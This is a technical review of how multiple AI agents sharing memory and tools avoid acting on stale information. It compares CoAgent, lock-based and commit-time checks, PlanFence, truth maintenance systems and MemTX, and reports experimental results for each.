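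CoAgent serves such reads from saved copies where it can. It saves a copy of a file after every change. It can't copy a list of running programs in the same way, but it can record the listing command's output after each change. If a query has to run on the live system, CoAgent undoes the later agents' changes, runs the query, and notifies those agents, which then decide whether to redo them.

Changes take effect immediately, so they may arrive in the wrong order. Every tool that makes a reversible change includes a script to undo it and saves the data the script needs. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and contents. If an earlier agent's change arrives late, the runtime handles it without a model's judgment. It undoes later agents' changes to the same item, applies the late one, and reapplies the others in order. If a later agent has overwritten the item,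 the runtime records the late change without applying it.

Some actions, such as making a payment or emailing someone outside the organisation, cannot be undone. CoAgent does not allow them until every agent with an earlier rank has committed.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the final result is serializable if three assumptions hold:

1. Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, whatever its place in the order.
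2. Every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and changes, and agents take in each notice before they act again.
3. An agent that gets a notice correctly works out which of its steps the change affects, and redoes those.

The third assumption is about a language model's judgment, which can be tested but not proved. The proof also applies only once all agents have finished and dealt with their notices. Before that, the live system can be wrong. In the replay, the canary kept the bad image for several seconds after geo was repaired. This did no harm because the canary had no running copies, but one already serving customers would have exposed them to the faulty software.

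The second assumption rules out free use of the command line, because a runtime can't tell in advance what an arbitrary command will read or change. CoAgent therefore has an extra agent, the ToolSmith, which may inspect the system but not change it. When a working agent needs something new, the ToolSmith turns the request into a tool with declared reads and writes and an undo script. In a test on 71 AIOpsLab tasks, it built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. Agents using these tools solved 63 tasks and took 20% less time than an agent with an ordinary command line, which solved 45. According to Lyu and colleagues, the agents did better because tools left over from earlier tasks gave them a checklist of likely faults; coordination had little to do with the improvement.

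### The ten-workload experiment

The canary case was one of ten workloads. Five came from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, which simulates office tasks such as handling email and calendars. Lyu and colleagues ran every workload ten times with each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. A run counted as correct if its outcome matched the result of the agents working one after the other, in either order.

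| Method | Speed compared with working in turn | Tokens compared with working in turn | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Wrong outcome in 87% of trials |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Misjudged notice in 5% of trials |

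Without coordination, two agents working at the same time did not double the speed, because one of the two tasks usually takes longer and determines the total time. Locking and optimistic control made far more outcomes correct, but lost nearly all the time the agents could have saved by working simultaneously. In the worst workload, optimistic control used 2.33 times as many tokens as having the agents work in turn.

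CoAgent's correctness was about 5% below that of agents working in turn. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received its notice and wrongly decided that the change didn't matter. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often but have not tested this. On a live system, one wrong outcome in every 20 conflicts could be too many, and, like the original failure, it would be silent.

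Neither benchmark has tasks that compete with each other, so the researchers paired a benchmark task with one they wrote to produce a textbook conflict. The results show how the methods behave when two agents conflict, but not how often that happens in practice. This setup is also unfavourable to optimistic control, which adds almost no overhead when there is no conflict.

### Stale generation and the case for locking first

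Khan, who divided an agent's operation into reading, generating and writing, starts from a narrower definition. An operation shows *stale generation* if another agent changes an item after the operation has read it and before the operation's own write takes effect, and the new value differs from the one it read:

time of A's read < time of B's write < time of A's write

The flight agent's booking for the outdated travel date fits this definition.

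Khan tested two protections in 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of method and workload. In the first workload, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before changing it. In the second, one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. In the third, one agent reports a problem in a ticket, a second sets its priority, and a third resolves it. The table shows the share of sessions with stale generation.

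| Method | Editor and reviewer | Planner and executor | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Lock before reading | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check at commit | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Khan designed these workloads too. The editor and reviewer always collide because both have to read the document before either changes it.

All three failures of the check at commit had the same cause. The reporting agent wrote a ticket, and the second agent read it and passed on its assessment without writing anything to the shared store. The reporting agent then wrote a new version of the ticket. The check ran only when an operation wrote something, so it never tested the second agent's reading, although the outdated assessment had already reached the next agent. The check could also miss the shop agent's reply to its customer, because the reply changes nothing in the shop's file. Khan also built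 a stricter version of the check that validates operations that only read.

Locking before the read leaves no such gap, because nothing else can change the item while the agent is using it. An agent that fails to get the lock can also stop before calling the model, though Khan's test software made the call anyway. Khan recommends locking where wasting a model call is worse than losing one agent's contribution.

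That loss can be large. In every session with the editor and the reviewer, both protections discarded the reviewer's change, so the document avoided an outdated review only by having no review at all. In scripted tests without a language model, locking dropped 41% of all operations and the check at commit rejected 21%. A real system would have to run many of these again.

Khan's cost measurements are also less favourable to locking than the recommendation suggests. Locking made the ticket sessions 62% more expensive with GPT-4o and 124% more expensive with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added almost nothing to the cost of the other two workloads. Khan detected no cost increase from the stricter check at commit when comparing sessions, although a more sensitive comparison showed about 8% more tokens in one workload.

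In a further test with up to 16 agents competing for the same items, the extra tokens used by checking at commit rose linearly with the share of commits that failed. Each failure led to about one repeated generation. When 9% of commits failed, the agents used about 10% more tokens, and the fitted line implies roughly 54% more when half of them fail. Optimistic control therefore adds few tokens when conflicts are rare, but Lyu and colleagues tested it only where they had made conflicts almost certain.

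There is little evidence on which situation is typical. Khan's detector found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from the MAST collection of agent failures. But few of those runs included an item that one agent read and another later changed, and Khan's software could not interpret the other half of the collection. Of six small systems modelled on published examples, the five without a shared, changeable store had no cases in 500 sessions. The sixth, in which three agents shared a workspace, had stale generation in 90 of 100 sessions.

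### Why the two papers recommend different remedies

Khan's operations are short. An agent names the few items it needs, the model generates once, and the result goes into the store. If another agent has locked one of the items, the runtime drops the operation, which prevents deadlock. Lyu and colleagues study whole tasks with many tool calls, in which agents discover what they need as they go. An agent looking for an unknown fault can't name its items in advance, and if it locks everything it looks at, no other agent can work.

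The papers also focus on preventing different problems. Khan's definition would not flag the release agent, because it had already created the canary when geo changed. It would flag the repair agent only if the whole list of deployments counted as one item. If each deployment were a separate item, the definition would flag neither agent, even though the run failed.

Serializability has the opposite gap, because it keeps the agents' results consistent with each other but doesn't ensure that an agent acts on the latest information. Suppose another agent had lowered the free-shipping threshold in the shop's file. The shop agent's wrong answer would still be serializable, because the agent would have given the same answer if it had finished before the other agent started. That answer would meet Khan's definition if the reply counted as a write. In CoAgent, if the shop agent ranked second, its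 reply would wait and a notice of the change would reach it in time. If it ranked first, it would get no notice and would give the wrong answer.

Unlike a lock, a notice works only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. In the Concord experiment, agents alerted to a changed file often did not reread it. CoAgent's notices are stronger than those alerts because they include the new value and the agent must process them before its next action.

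However, a lock guards against every change, including many that don't matter. Khan reran cases of stale generation with the current value. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the ticket-resolving agent's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. Most of the editor's conflicts with other agents were therefore harmless, and blocking or restarting it each time would have gained nothing. This supports CoAgent's premise that someone should judge whether a change matters, but doesn't show whether the agent itself should be the judge.

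Experience elsewhere doesn't favour locks for long tasks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in January 2026 that it had first coordinated its agents with locks on a shared file. Agents kept locks too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without one. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. Cursor then tried optimistic control, which was simpler and more robust but left deeper problems unsolved. A runtime that managed the locks itself, instead of leaving that to the agents, would avoid forgotten locks, but agents would still have to queue.

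*Atomix* (2026) compares the methods on shop orders that one agent tries to cancel while another changes the address. Locking the whole workflow kept the orders correct but made agents wait even when they were handling different orders. Checking at commit involved no waiting, but only one agent's work was accepted per run, with three commits rejected when there were four agents and seven when there were eight. Yang and colleagues conclude that "neither approach dominates", and that the choice depends on how often agents conflict and on whether waiting is worse than repeating work.

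CoAgent can notify and repair only because it can reverse what agents have done. Before an action that can't be undone, such as a payment or an outside email, it makes an agent wait, much as a lock would. An agent whose task consists mostly of such actions gains little from notices, because it would spend most of its time waiting for the agents ranked before it.

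## A shipping plan inherited from another agent

Locks, commit checks and notices protect the items that an agent has read itself, but an agent that takes over a plan may never have read the information behind it. Chen and colleagues, at Purdue University and the University of Exeter, built PlanFence for this situation, which they illustrate with a cancelled order.

A planning agent reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and writes a plan to ship the goods. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody rewrites the plan. Later a second agent, the executor, retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement from shared memory, follows the plan, and ships the order.

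The latest plan is based on a requirement that is now out of date. A search for newer versions would not reveal this, because there is no newer plan and the executor already has the cancellation.

### Two kinds of currency

Chen and colleagues compare three versions of each item x that a pending action depends on. F(x) is the version the planner used, C(x) is the version the executor holds, and H(x) is the version the item's owner currently has.

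The action is *observation-current* if the executor's copies are up to date:

C(x) = H(x) for every x the action depends on

It is *derivation-current* if the plan's inputs are up to date:

F(x) = H(x) for every x the action depends on

Neither property implies the other, as two cases with the same requirement show.

| Case | Planner used (F) | Executor holds (C) | Owner has (H) | Observation-current | Derivation-current |
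|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan, executor has seen the cancellation | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| New plan, executor has not seen the cancellation | 4 | 3 | 4 | No | Yes |

In the lower row, the planner has learned of the cancellation and written a new plan, but the executor's copy of the requirement is out of date. The executor would be right to follow the new plan.

An agent can also inherit a plan from its own past. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a travel itinerary and leaves its team for a while. By the time it returns, its teammates have switched hotels, and the railway has changed the departure time. The itinerary still accurately records what the agent knew when it left, but the agent can no longer act on all of it.

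### Thirty runs without a check

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any check on the plans. Five agents using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, handled reservations, orders and software deployments, and the requirement changed while they worked.

| Plan's requirement | Executor's copy | Action | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Current | Wrong | 15 |
| Old | Current | Right | 10 |
| Old | Old | Wrong | 3 |
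| Current | Current | Right | 2 |

In 25 runs the executor had both an old plan and the current requirement, which conflicted. It took the wrong action in 15 runs. In the other ten it resolved the conflict correctly without help, though the reason isn't clear from the logs.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose to count stale plans only after looking at the runs. They had planned to count executors with an old copy of the requirement and had set a threshold of 15, but found only three. They treat the stale-plan count as a reason for further tests.

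The plans mentioned the requirement in their text but didn't link to the stored version, so no program could have checked them. People who review plans have a similar difficulty. *Waypoint* (2026), which reports interviews with users of coding agents, finds that a plan's validity depends on inputs the plan doesn't show. One participant described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki. This plan left out the restriction rather than relying on an outdated one, but the reviewer had nothing to look up in either case. Another participant would read at most one page of a plan before accepting it.

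### How PlanFence checks a plan

In PlanFence, a change to a stored record creates a new record and leaves the old one unchanged. The software computes each record's ID from its contents, so the new record gets a new ID. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches the IDs of the records it had put in the planner's context.

The application does this because a model's own account of what it used is unreliable. Khan had agents list the items they had used at each step, and a human annotator judged that they had not used 49% of the items they listed. Agents also leave things out. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), a study of assistants that give outdated advice, points out that a draft states only some of the premises it depends on. The missing ones often concern the facts that have changed.

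The developer decides which actions need protection and declares what each one depends on. Before a protected action takes effect, the check runs as follows.

1. The application notes which version of each dependency the executor holds.
2. PlanFence follows the links back from the plan to find the version of each dependency that the plan came from.
3. It asks each dependency's owner for the current version.
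4. If all three versions agree for every dependency, the action goes ahead.
5. If they don't, PlanFence fetches any new content that the executor lacks and requests a replacement plan. The agent writes one, the application attaches links to its inputs, and the check runs again.
6. If the replacement fails too, PlanFence blocks the action.

It also blocks the action if a record is missing or an owner doesn't answer.

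For the cancelled order, the links lead to version 3, while the executor and the owner both have version 4. The executor writes a new plan from the cancellation without needing to fetch anything. The new plan passes, and the goods stay in the warehouse.

The chain of links can be longer. If the planner worked from a colleague's review, the plan links to the review and the review links to version 3 of the requirement. PlanFence searches past the review, which is not a declared dependency, and stops at the requirement. Chen and colleagues call the set of versions where the search stops the *dependency frontier*.

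The stopping rule matters because a requirement may link to its own earlier versions. A search that continued past version 4 would reach version 3 and find an outdated input behind every plan. PlanFence still searches every branch. If a plan draws on a review of version 3 and a cost estimate made from version 4, both versions end up on the frontier, and PlanFence blocks the action because it can't determine which version the plan followed.

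Downloading version 4 to the executor doesn't change the links in the old plan, so refreshing an agent's memory can't make a stale plan look current. This avoids the failure in Khan's earlier experiment, where software updated the record of what an agent had read but left the agent's output unchanged.

Requiring all three versions to agree is stricter than derivation currency. In the lower row of the table of cases, PlanFence would fetch version 4 for the executor and request a new plan even though the existing one was right, which adds one unnecessary call to the model.

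### What a log of the executor's reads misses

Khan's S-Bus server logs the version of every item an agent fetches from the shared store and checks that log when the agent tries to save its work. If any version has changed, the server rejects the work, and the agent has to read the new version and try again.

In Khan's example, four agents are fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read a database schema written for PostgreSQL. Another agent then switches the schema to SQLite. Without a check, the first two would save a migration script and a set of tests for the wrong database, and nothing would report an error. S-Bus rejects both agents' work, and they redo it from the new schema.

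Khan also tested S-Bus on 80 runs in which four agents designed the parts of a data pipeline. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another agent's part. With it on, none of 638 did, and every agent finished despite about 15 rejections per run. Khan did not measure whether the designs were better.

The log records only what agents fetch through the server. In a coding test with GPT-4o-mini, agents fetched the item in the same step for only 26.1% of their references to shared items. For the rest, they relied on text already in their context. The log can still cover these later uses because it keeps earlier reads for the whole session. If an agent fetches an item at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the log still has the version from step 5. Over a whole session, the log contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used, but those reports are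 unreliable.

The log fails after a handoff because the executor works in a different session from the planner. Khan warns that when work passes from one system to another, neither system's log covers the reads that work relied on, and recommends that developers declare those reads explicitly.

Chen and colleagues tested both situations by replaying 30 recorded decisions through S-Bus. They left its checking code unchanged and varied only the versions they gave it. The table shows how many changes each method detected.

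| When the requirement changed | S-Bus, session log only | S-Bus with the planner's versions | PlanFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After planning, within one session | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Before an executor took over the plan | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

PlanFence missed one case in each row because its software timed out while starting.

In every handoff, the session log check missed the stale plan because the executor had read the cancellation. Its log listed version 4 of the requirement, which matched the version in the store, so the check passed even though the plan was based on an earlier version.

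The result follows almost directly from how S-Bus works, and it doesn't show how often such handoffs occur. But it does show that the check itself was adequate and only lacked the list of versions that the planner had read. The standard handoffs of OpenAI, LangChain and A2A don't require anyone to pass on such a list.

S-Bus was as safe as PlanFence when it used the planner's versions. The main difference is where the versions are kept. With S-Bus, the application must carry the planner's read set across each handoff and check it against one logical store. PlanFence puts the links in the plan, so any agent that receives the plan can use them. PlanFence can also query owners that run separate stores. MemTX, another memory system, keeps such links in a central service.

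### Links need something to follow them

PlanFence follows the links automatically. Leaving that choice to the model can go badly, as Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, found.

An agent inherited six one-line notes about a company's marketing, each with a link to its source, and could open two sources before deciding. According to one note, a targeted discount had lost customers and nobody should use it again. In half the runs, a later record had withdrawn this ban. The agent would have seen the withdrawal if it had opened the note's source.

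Six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened that source in about one run in five. Where the ban had been lifted, 116 of their 150 decisions still followed the outdated note. When the experiment's software used one of the two openings to show the agent that source, that number fell to five. On ten other models, the same intervention raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 92 to 247 out of 250.

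When Nakayashiki replaced the ban with neutral text, the models opened the note's source in 67% of runs, so they were not ignoring the note in general. Agents apparently check a note less when it reads like a settled rule, even though rules are the most important thing for them to get right.

The intervention relied on the experimenter's knowledge of which note mattered, which a real system wouldn't have. But agents also did well when they could open four of the six sources, choosing the right one 88.7% of the time. In the one setting where Nakayashiki tried it, a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit one of the options worked as well as the intervention. Adding the date of the latest source to each note did not clearly help. PlanFence checks every declared dependency before the action, which avoids the choice.

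### A correct action that an auditor undid

Chen and colleagues then tested whether agents could recover from a stale plan during live work. They ran 30 tasks with each method, again using five Qwen agents, and changed the requirement once between planning and action.

| Method | Wrong main actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the executor's memory after it chooses an action | 30 | 0 of 30 |
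| Check the plan's inputs through a central store | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| PlanFence | 0 | 30 of 30 |

The agents recovered with one replacement plan per task. However, the comparison puts memory refreshing at a disadvantage because the new requirement arrived after the executor had decided.

In a later round, the researchers therefore gave the executor the current requirement before it decided. It then chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks, without any check on the plan. The two exceptions were both orders in which it kept the old choice of warehouse.

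Yet none of the 30 tasks succeeded. Each workflow ended with an auditor, an agent that reviews the outcome and corrects mistakes. The auditor still had the old requirement, so it mistook the executor's correct action for an error and undid it.

With PlanFence, all 30 tasks in this round succeeded, because its repair procedure passes the new requirement to the auditor along with the new plan. Refreshing the auditor's memory alone might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test that. The auditor's correction also depended on a premise, which the team had checked no more than the original plan's.

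One replacement plan is enough only if the requirement stays the same while the agent writes it. Chen and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded decisions with artificial writing delays and random further changes. If changes arrive at an average rate of λ per second and writing takes δ seconds, the chance that none arrives during writing is e^(−λδ). With a two-second delay and one change every four seconds, the chance is 61%, so about 18 of 30 runs should finish, and PlanFence completed 16. With two changes per second, the chance is less than 2%, and PlanFence blocked all 30 runs. The central store did equally well at both rates. When the same number of changes affected only an unrelated item, both methods completed every run.

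In these tests, the requirement alternated between two states, so a second change could restore the state the plan had assumed. PlanFence would still block the plan, because every change creates a record with a new ID. This prevents cancelled orders from shipping, but it might also delay a valid order until the requirement stops changing or a person intervenes.

### What the check cannot guarantee

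PlanFence's guarantee depends on each item having one owner that honestly reports its current version. It also depends on the application accurately recording a plan's inputs and the store keeping old records for as long as any plan relies on them. The developer also has to declare every input that matters to the action.

Declaring everything is difficult. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) shows this with another Django task. One agent changed a shared component and deleted one of its stored values. A second agent started only after the first had finished, as planned, but its code still read the deleted value in a debugging routine. Both agents reported success, but the combined program failed its tests. The plan specified the order of the tasks but left out that dependency. The researchers then fed the failed plan back to the planner to find what it had missed.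 The repaired plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as doing the tasks one after another.

Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything that an agent sees through its tools and instructions. In PlanFence, developers can safely declare every record they gave the planner, although this causes some needless replanning and blocking. They can't safely declare items at random, because PlanFence always blocks the action if the plan has no recorded version of a declared item.

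PlanFence compares IDs, which needs no model and involves no guesswork, but it can follow only the links that the application has recorded. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a change of destination makes a train recommendation useless, although no later message mentions the train. If the recommendation links to the destination, comparing versions is enough to expose the problem. If it doesn't, something has to infer the connection, and their system, TRACE, uses a language model to do so. On a test of such unstated conflicts, TRACE scored between 52% and 89%, depending on the model, while the best of five other methods scored between 27% and 70%. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the less token-intensive of those methods.

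A plan can pass the check and still be wrong. When Chen and colleagues replayed their 30 recorded decisions with no change to the requirement, PlanFence correctly allowed them all, but two were wrong because the model had made a mistake. An up-to-date plan can also break a rule or exceed the agent's authority.

The check also leaves a time gap. If an action depends on a price and a stock level, PlanFence asks two owners, whose answers may describe different moments. An input can also change after the last owner has replied. In the tests with repeated changes, an input changed this way for one of the 252 actions PlanFence allowed, about 9 milliseconds after the reply reached the executor's memory. Closing the gap requires a conditional write, or an equivalent, at the point where the action takes effect.

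### When checking costs less than announcing

PlanFence contacts owners each time an agent is about to act. Owners could instead announce every change to all the other agents, so that an executor can compare the plan's inputs with versions it already has. Both methods need the links in the plan, but they differ in when the agents communicate.

Suppose there are N agents, and the shared items change ρ times for every protected action. Each change takes N − 1 announcements. If one announcement costs c, the cost of announcing per action is

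ρ × (N − 1) × c

Checking costs nothing until an agent acts. If the action has d dependencies, each query costs q, and the check runs ν times, the cost per action is

ν × d × q

Setting the two equal gives the threshold above which checking is cheaper:

ρ* = (ν × d × q) / ((N − 1) × c)

Take five agents and an action with one dependency. The check runs twice, once to find that the plan is stale and once to approve its replacement. A query involves a question and an answer, so suppose it costs twice as much as an announcement. The threshold is then

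ρ* = (2 × 1 × 2c) / (4 × c) = 1

With one change per action, announcing changes and checking for them each take as much work as four announcements. With four changes per action, announcing takes 16 announcements, while checking still takes as much work as four. With one change for every four actions, announcing takes one announcement.

The threshold depends on the workload. It falls to one half with nine agents, because each change then has to reach eight others. It rises to four if the action has four dependencies. It also falls to one half with five agents when changes are rare, because most plans then pass the first time and the check runs only once.

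Chen and colleagues measured both methods by replaying recorded decisions over simulated connections, using delays from AT&T's mobile network. The tests used five agents and one dependency per action.

| Changes per action | Delay, announcing | Delay, checking | Data sent, announcing | Data sent, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
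| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

As the formula predicts, the overhead of announcing rises steadily as changes become more frequent, while the overhead of checking stays almost level. The threshold at which checking becomes better depends on whether overhead is measured in data or delay. The two methods sent the same amount of data at one change for every four actions, a lower threshold than in the worked example. Measured by delay, the threshold was higher than in the example, between one and four changes per action, because the agent has to wait for the owner's answer even when nothing has changed. The researchers' rule of thumb is to announce changes if there is at most one per action and to check otherwise. Machine-learning models trained to choose between the methods did not consistently do better than this rule.

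These delays are modest compared with the time a model call takes. A typical call in the live tests took about 0.6 seconds, so checking added less than half a call's time per action, and announcing added about two calls' time at the highest rate. These figures exclude the call that writes a replacement plan, which any method that catches a stale plan has to make.

Announcing less often saves time but lets agents act on stale plans. With about four changes per action, announcing at every second step cut the delay from 403 to 333 milliseconds, but 42 of 330 actions relied on outdated inputs. Announcing at every sixteenth step cut the delay to 61 milliseconds, but 291 of the 330 actions relied on outdated inputs. At this rate of change, keeping the versions in one central service was safe but slower than either method, with a delay of 509 milliseconds.

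PlanFence also reduces traffic by checking only declared dependencies. When the shared memory grew from 8 items to 128, its traffic stayed at 8.1 KiB per action, while traffic for a system that checked every item rose from 16.4 to 81.7 KiB. The advantage disappears when an action depends on most of what the agents share. With all eight items declared, PlanFence sent 36.8 KiB per action and the system that checked everything sent 34.1. A developer can keep traffic low by declaring few dependencies, but PlanFence won't detect a change to any input left off the list.

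## Tracing which decisions rest on a changed assumption

PlanFence starts from an action that is about to happen and follows the plan's links back to its inputs. When an assumption fails, a team may also need to start from that assumption and find every belief, plan and decision that rests on it, including those nobody is about to act on.

AI researchers worked out a general method for tracing what depends on a changed assumption in the 1970s. A *truth maintenance system* stores each belief with the reasons for it, and uses those reasons to find which other beliefs must be removed when one turns out to be false. Jon Doyle described such a system in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT (McAllester, *Truth Maintenance*, 1990) and published it in a journal the next year.

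### Six beliefs about one order

Suppose the shop's agent is handling an order worth 60 while free shipping still starts at 100. It stores six beliefs.

| Belief | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|
| Free shipping starts at 100 | The shop's file |
| The order is worth 60 | The order form |
| The customer wants standard post | The customer's message |
| The customer owes a shipping fee | The threshold and the order's value together |
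| Email the customer about adding goods to avoid the fee | The fee |
| Send the parcel by standard post | Either the fee, since paid shipping means standard post, or the customer's request |

A reason that combines several beliefs holds only if all of them hold, but a belief with two separate reasons needs only one of them to hold. If someone lowers the threshold to 50, the system takes these steps.

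1. It withdraws the belief that free shipping starts at 100.
2. The fee has only one reason, which includes the old threshold, so the system withdraws the fee.
3. The email's only reason was the fee, so the system withdraws the email.
4. The choice of standard post has lost one of its two reasons. The customer's request still holds, so the choice stands.
5. Nothing else rests on a withdrawn belief, so the system stops.

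The same records can also be followed backward, from a belief to the assumptions behind it. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, used them this way so that a program that had hit a contradiction could return to one of those assumptions instead of undoing its latest choice. Doyle later pointed out that the method applies to much more than beliefs, so it can also apply to an email.

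*An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a later design that avoids the step-by-step search by labeling each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. The fee and the email are each supported only by {threshold, value}, while standard post is supported by either {threshold, value} or {request}. When the threshold changes, the system ignores every set that includes it, which leaves the fee and the email without support, while standard post still has {request}. If the shop restores the old threshold, the old labels apply again. However, the number of sets can become very large, since 20 assumptions can form more than a million combinations.

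Both designs pair a problem solver that draws conclusions with a truth maintenance system that records them. The problem solvers of the time applied explicit rules, so they could report exactly which beliefs each conclusion used. A language model produces no such record as it writes, so something else has to work out which beliefs its conclusions used.

### A choice of editing technology

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a verifier, which follows a conversation, maps what each claim rests on, and checks whether the next statement still has support. In one test conversation that the researchers wrote, three colleagues have six weeks to build a feature that lets users edit documents together.

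The team rejects writing its own software as too risky in six weeks. It prefers Yjs, a library that merges simultaneous edits. If users' computers exchanged edits directly, permissions would be hard to enforce, so the team decides to send all edits through a central server. Bob, an engineer, warns that the extra data Yjs stores could grow to 10 to 50 times the size of a document's content, and that replacing Yjs later would take six months. Alice, the product lead, chooses it anyway on three assumptions:

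1. Documents are short, at 5 to 10 pages.
2. People edit a document for a few days and then only read it.
3. The company has not confirmed its plans for project documents that people would edit for months.

A week later, the company confirms those plans. The verifier must now flag the choice of Yjs but leave the access-control decision alone, because the need to enforce permissions doesn't depend on how long people edit a document. The decision not to write new software also stands, because the deadline hasn't changed.

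The decision to use Yjs links directly to the third assumption, so the search takes only one step here. If documents became long instead, the search would go from the first assumption to two of Bob's judgments that Yjs was safe for now, then to the two Yjs designs those judgments supported, and finally to the decision.

### How the verifier builds and searches its map

The second model, called the Interpreter, sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations and identifies the claims involved. Ordinary software then updates the map.

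| Operation | Effect on the map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a claim that rests on no other | We have six weeks |
| Hypothesize | Adds a proposal with links to its support | Use Yjs with a central server |
| Support | Links new evidence to a claim | Yjs works with our editor |
| Undermine | Marks a claim as weakened | Direct connections make permissions hard |
| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | The long-running documents are going ahead |
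| Expand awareness | Adds an option nobody had considered | We could use an existing library |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled and records any dissent | We're going with Yjs |
| Question | Adds an open question | Will document size matter at launch? |

To find what a failed assumption *b* affects, the software first collects the records that list *b* as support. It then repeatedly adds the records that rest on anything already collected:

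X₀ = {records that rest directly on b}

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ {records that rest directly on anything in Xₖ}

The search stops when a round adds no new records. It examines each record and link at most once, so its running time grows at most linearly with the total number of records and links. It reports the affected records without changing their status.

To check a new statement, the verifier follows the links back from the statement's record and requires every claim it reaches to be in good standing. If the statement has no record, the check fails.

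This is stricter than Doyle's method because it treats every recorded support as necessary. In the shop example, the verifier would flag standard post when the threshold changed, even though the customer had asked for it. So each piece of evidence added for a claim is another way for it to fail later. A needless review usually does less harm than a missed one, but a large project could have many needless reviews. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes another recent repair method that, like Doyle's, keeps conclusions that have independent support.

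### How accurate the verifier is

The search is reliable when the links are correct. He et al. tested it on 64 questions from RECON, a benchmark of fictional investigations that supplies the correct links. The full search found the complete set of affected records in all 64 cases, while a search that looked only one step ahead found it in 13. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also followed the written dependencies well. It got all 64 questions right when it saw only the relevant chain of evidence. With the whole case outline of about 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and included one extra record in each of the other three.

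The software is much cheaper to run than GPT-4o. Each search takes under a microsecond for conversations of up to 2,000 turns, while each of GPT-4o's answers from the full outline costs about 13 cents. However, the speed test used artificial maps in which a failed assumption affected less than one record on average, and searches that find more records take longer.

The Interpreter's accuracy depends on the material. On a logic benchmark with explicit edits, GPT-4o as Interpreter recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a relevant premise. In the editing conversation, the two best of four models labelled every operation correctly in just under two thirds of turns, and the weakest in a third. Those scores cover only the operations, so a correctly labelled decision can still lack a link to one of its assumptions.

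He and colleagues also tested whether the map helps models answer questions. With the verifier, GPT-4o gave the right conclusion after all seven successive edits in 35% of the logic scenarios, compared with 24% when it used ordinary text search to find relevant statements. In long open-ended conversations, the average score for five models rose from 0.20 to 0.25 out of 1 on questions involving a revised premise and stayed about the same on other questions.

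The Interpreter used 96,600 tokens to build the map from a 6,000-token stream. After about 16 questions, this approach had used fewer tokens in total than giving the model the whole stream each time.

### Repairing the affected records

Unlike the verifier, MemTX, a shared memory for agents, also changes the records that rest on a withdrawn one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, give the example of an agent that looks up order 841 and records that the order qualifies for a refund. Another record summarises this in the customer's profile, and an agent pays the refund. If the lookup turns out to be wrong, MemTX follows the links from it to the records that depend on it and treats each one according to its type.

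| Type of record | Repair |
|---|---|
| Belief | MemTX revokes it |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | MemTX blocks its use until an agent rebuilds it from valid sources |
| Reversible action | MemTX logs that someone has to reverse it |
| Irreversible action | MemTX logs it as damage that can't be undone |

MemTX is also designed to keep bad records from causing irreversible actions. A new record is tentative until it passes checks on its evidence, its period of validity, conflicts with other records, and the records it came from. While records are tentative, MemTX blocks irreversible actions such as refunds and outside emails.

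Li and colleagues checked about 5.5 million states of the system, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. Unlike a model in TLA+, this tested the actual program. They found a bug in which cancelling a transaction did not withdraw everything that depended on it. After fixing it, they found no violations.

They then compared MemTX with eight other methods, including their own version of Khan's. The main test had 90 cases, of which 30 were legitimate tasks, so a method couldn't score well by blocking everything. A harder set of 56 cases combined several problems. The table gives the percentage of cases handled correctly.

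| Model | MemTX, main test | Best other method | MemTX, harder test | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 82 | 88 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81 | 68 | 52 | 45 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94 | 83 | 89 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 81 | 91 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 93 | 77 |

In 24 further refund scenarios, MemTX was the only method that never led to a harmful action with any model. With GPT-5.5, the method that had narrowly beaten it in the main test caused harm in a quarter of the scenarios.

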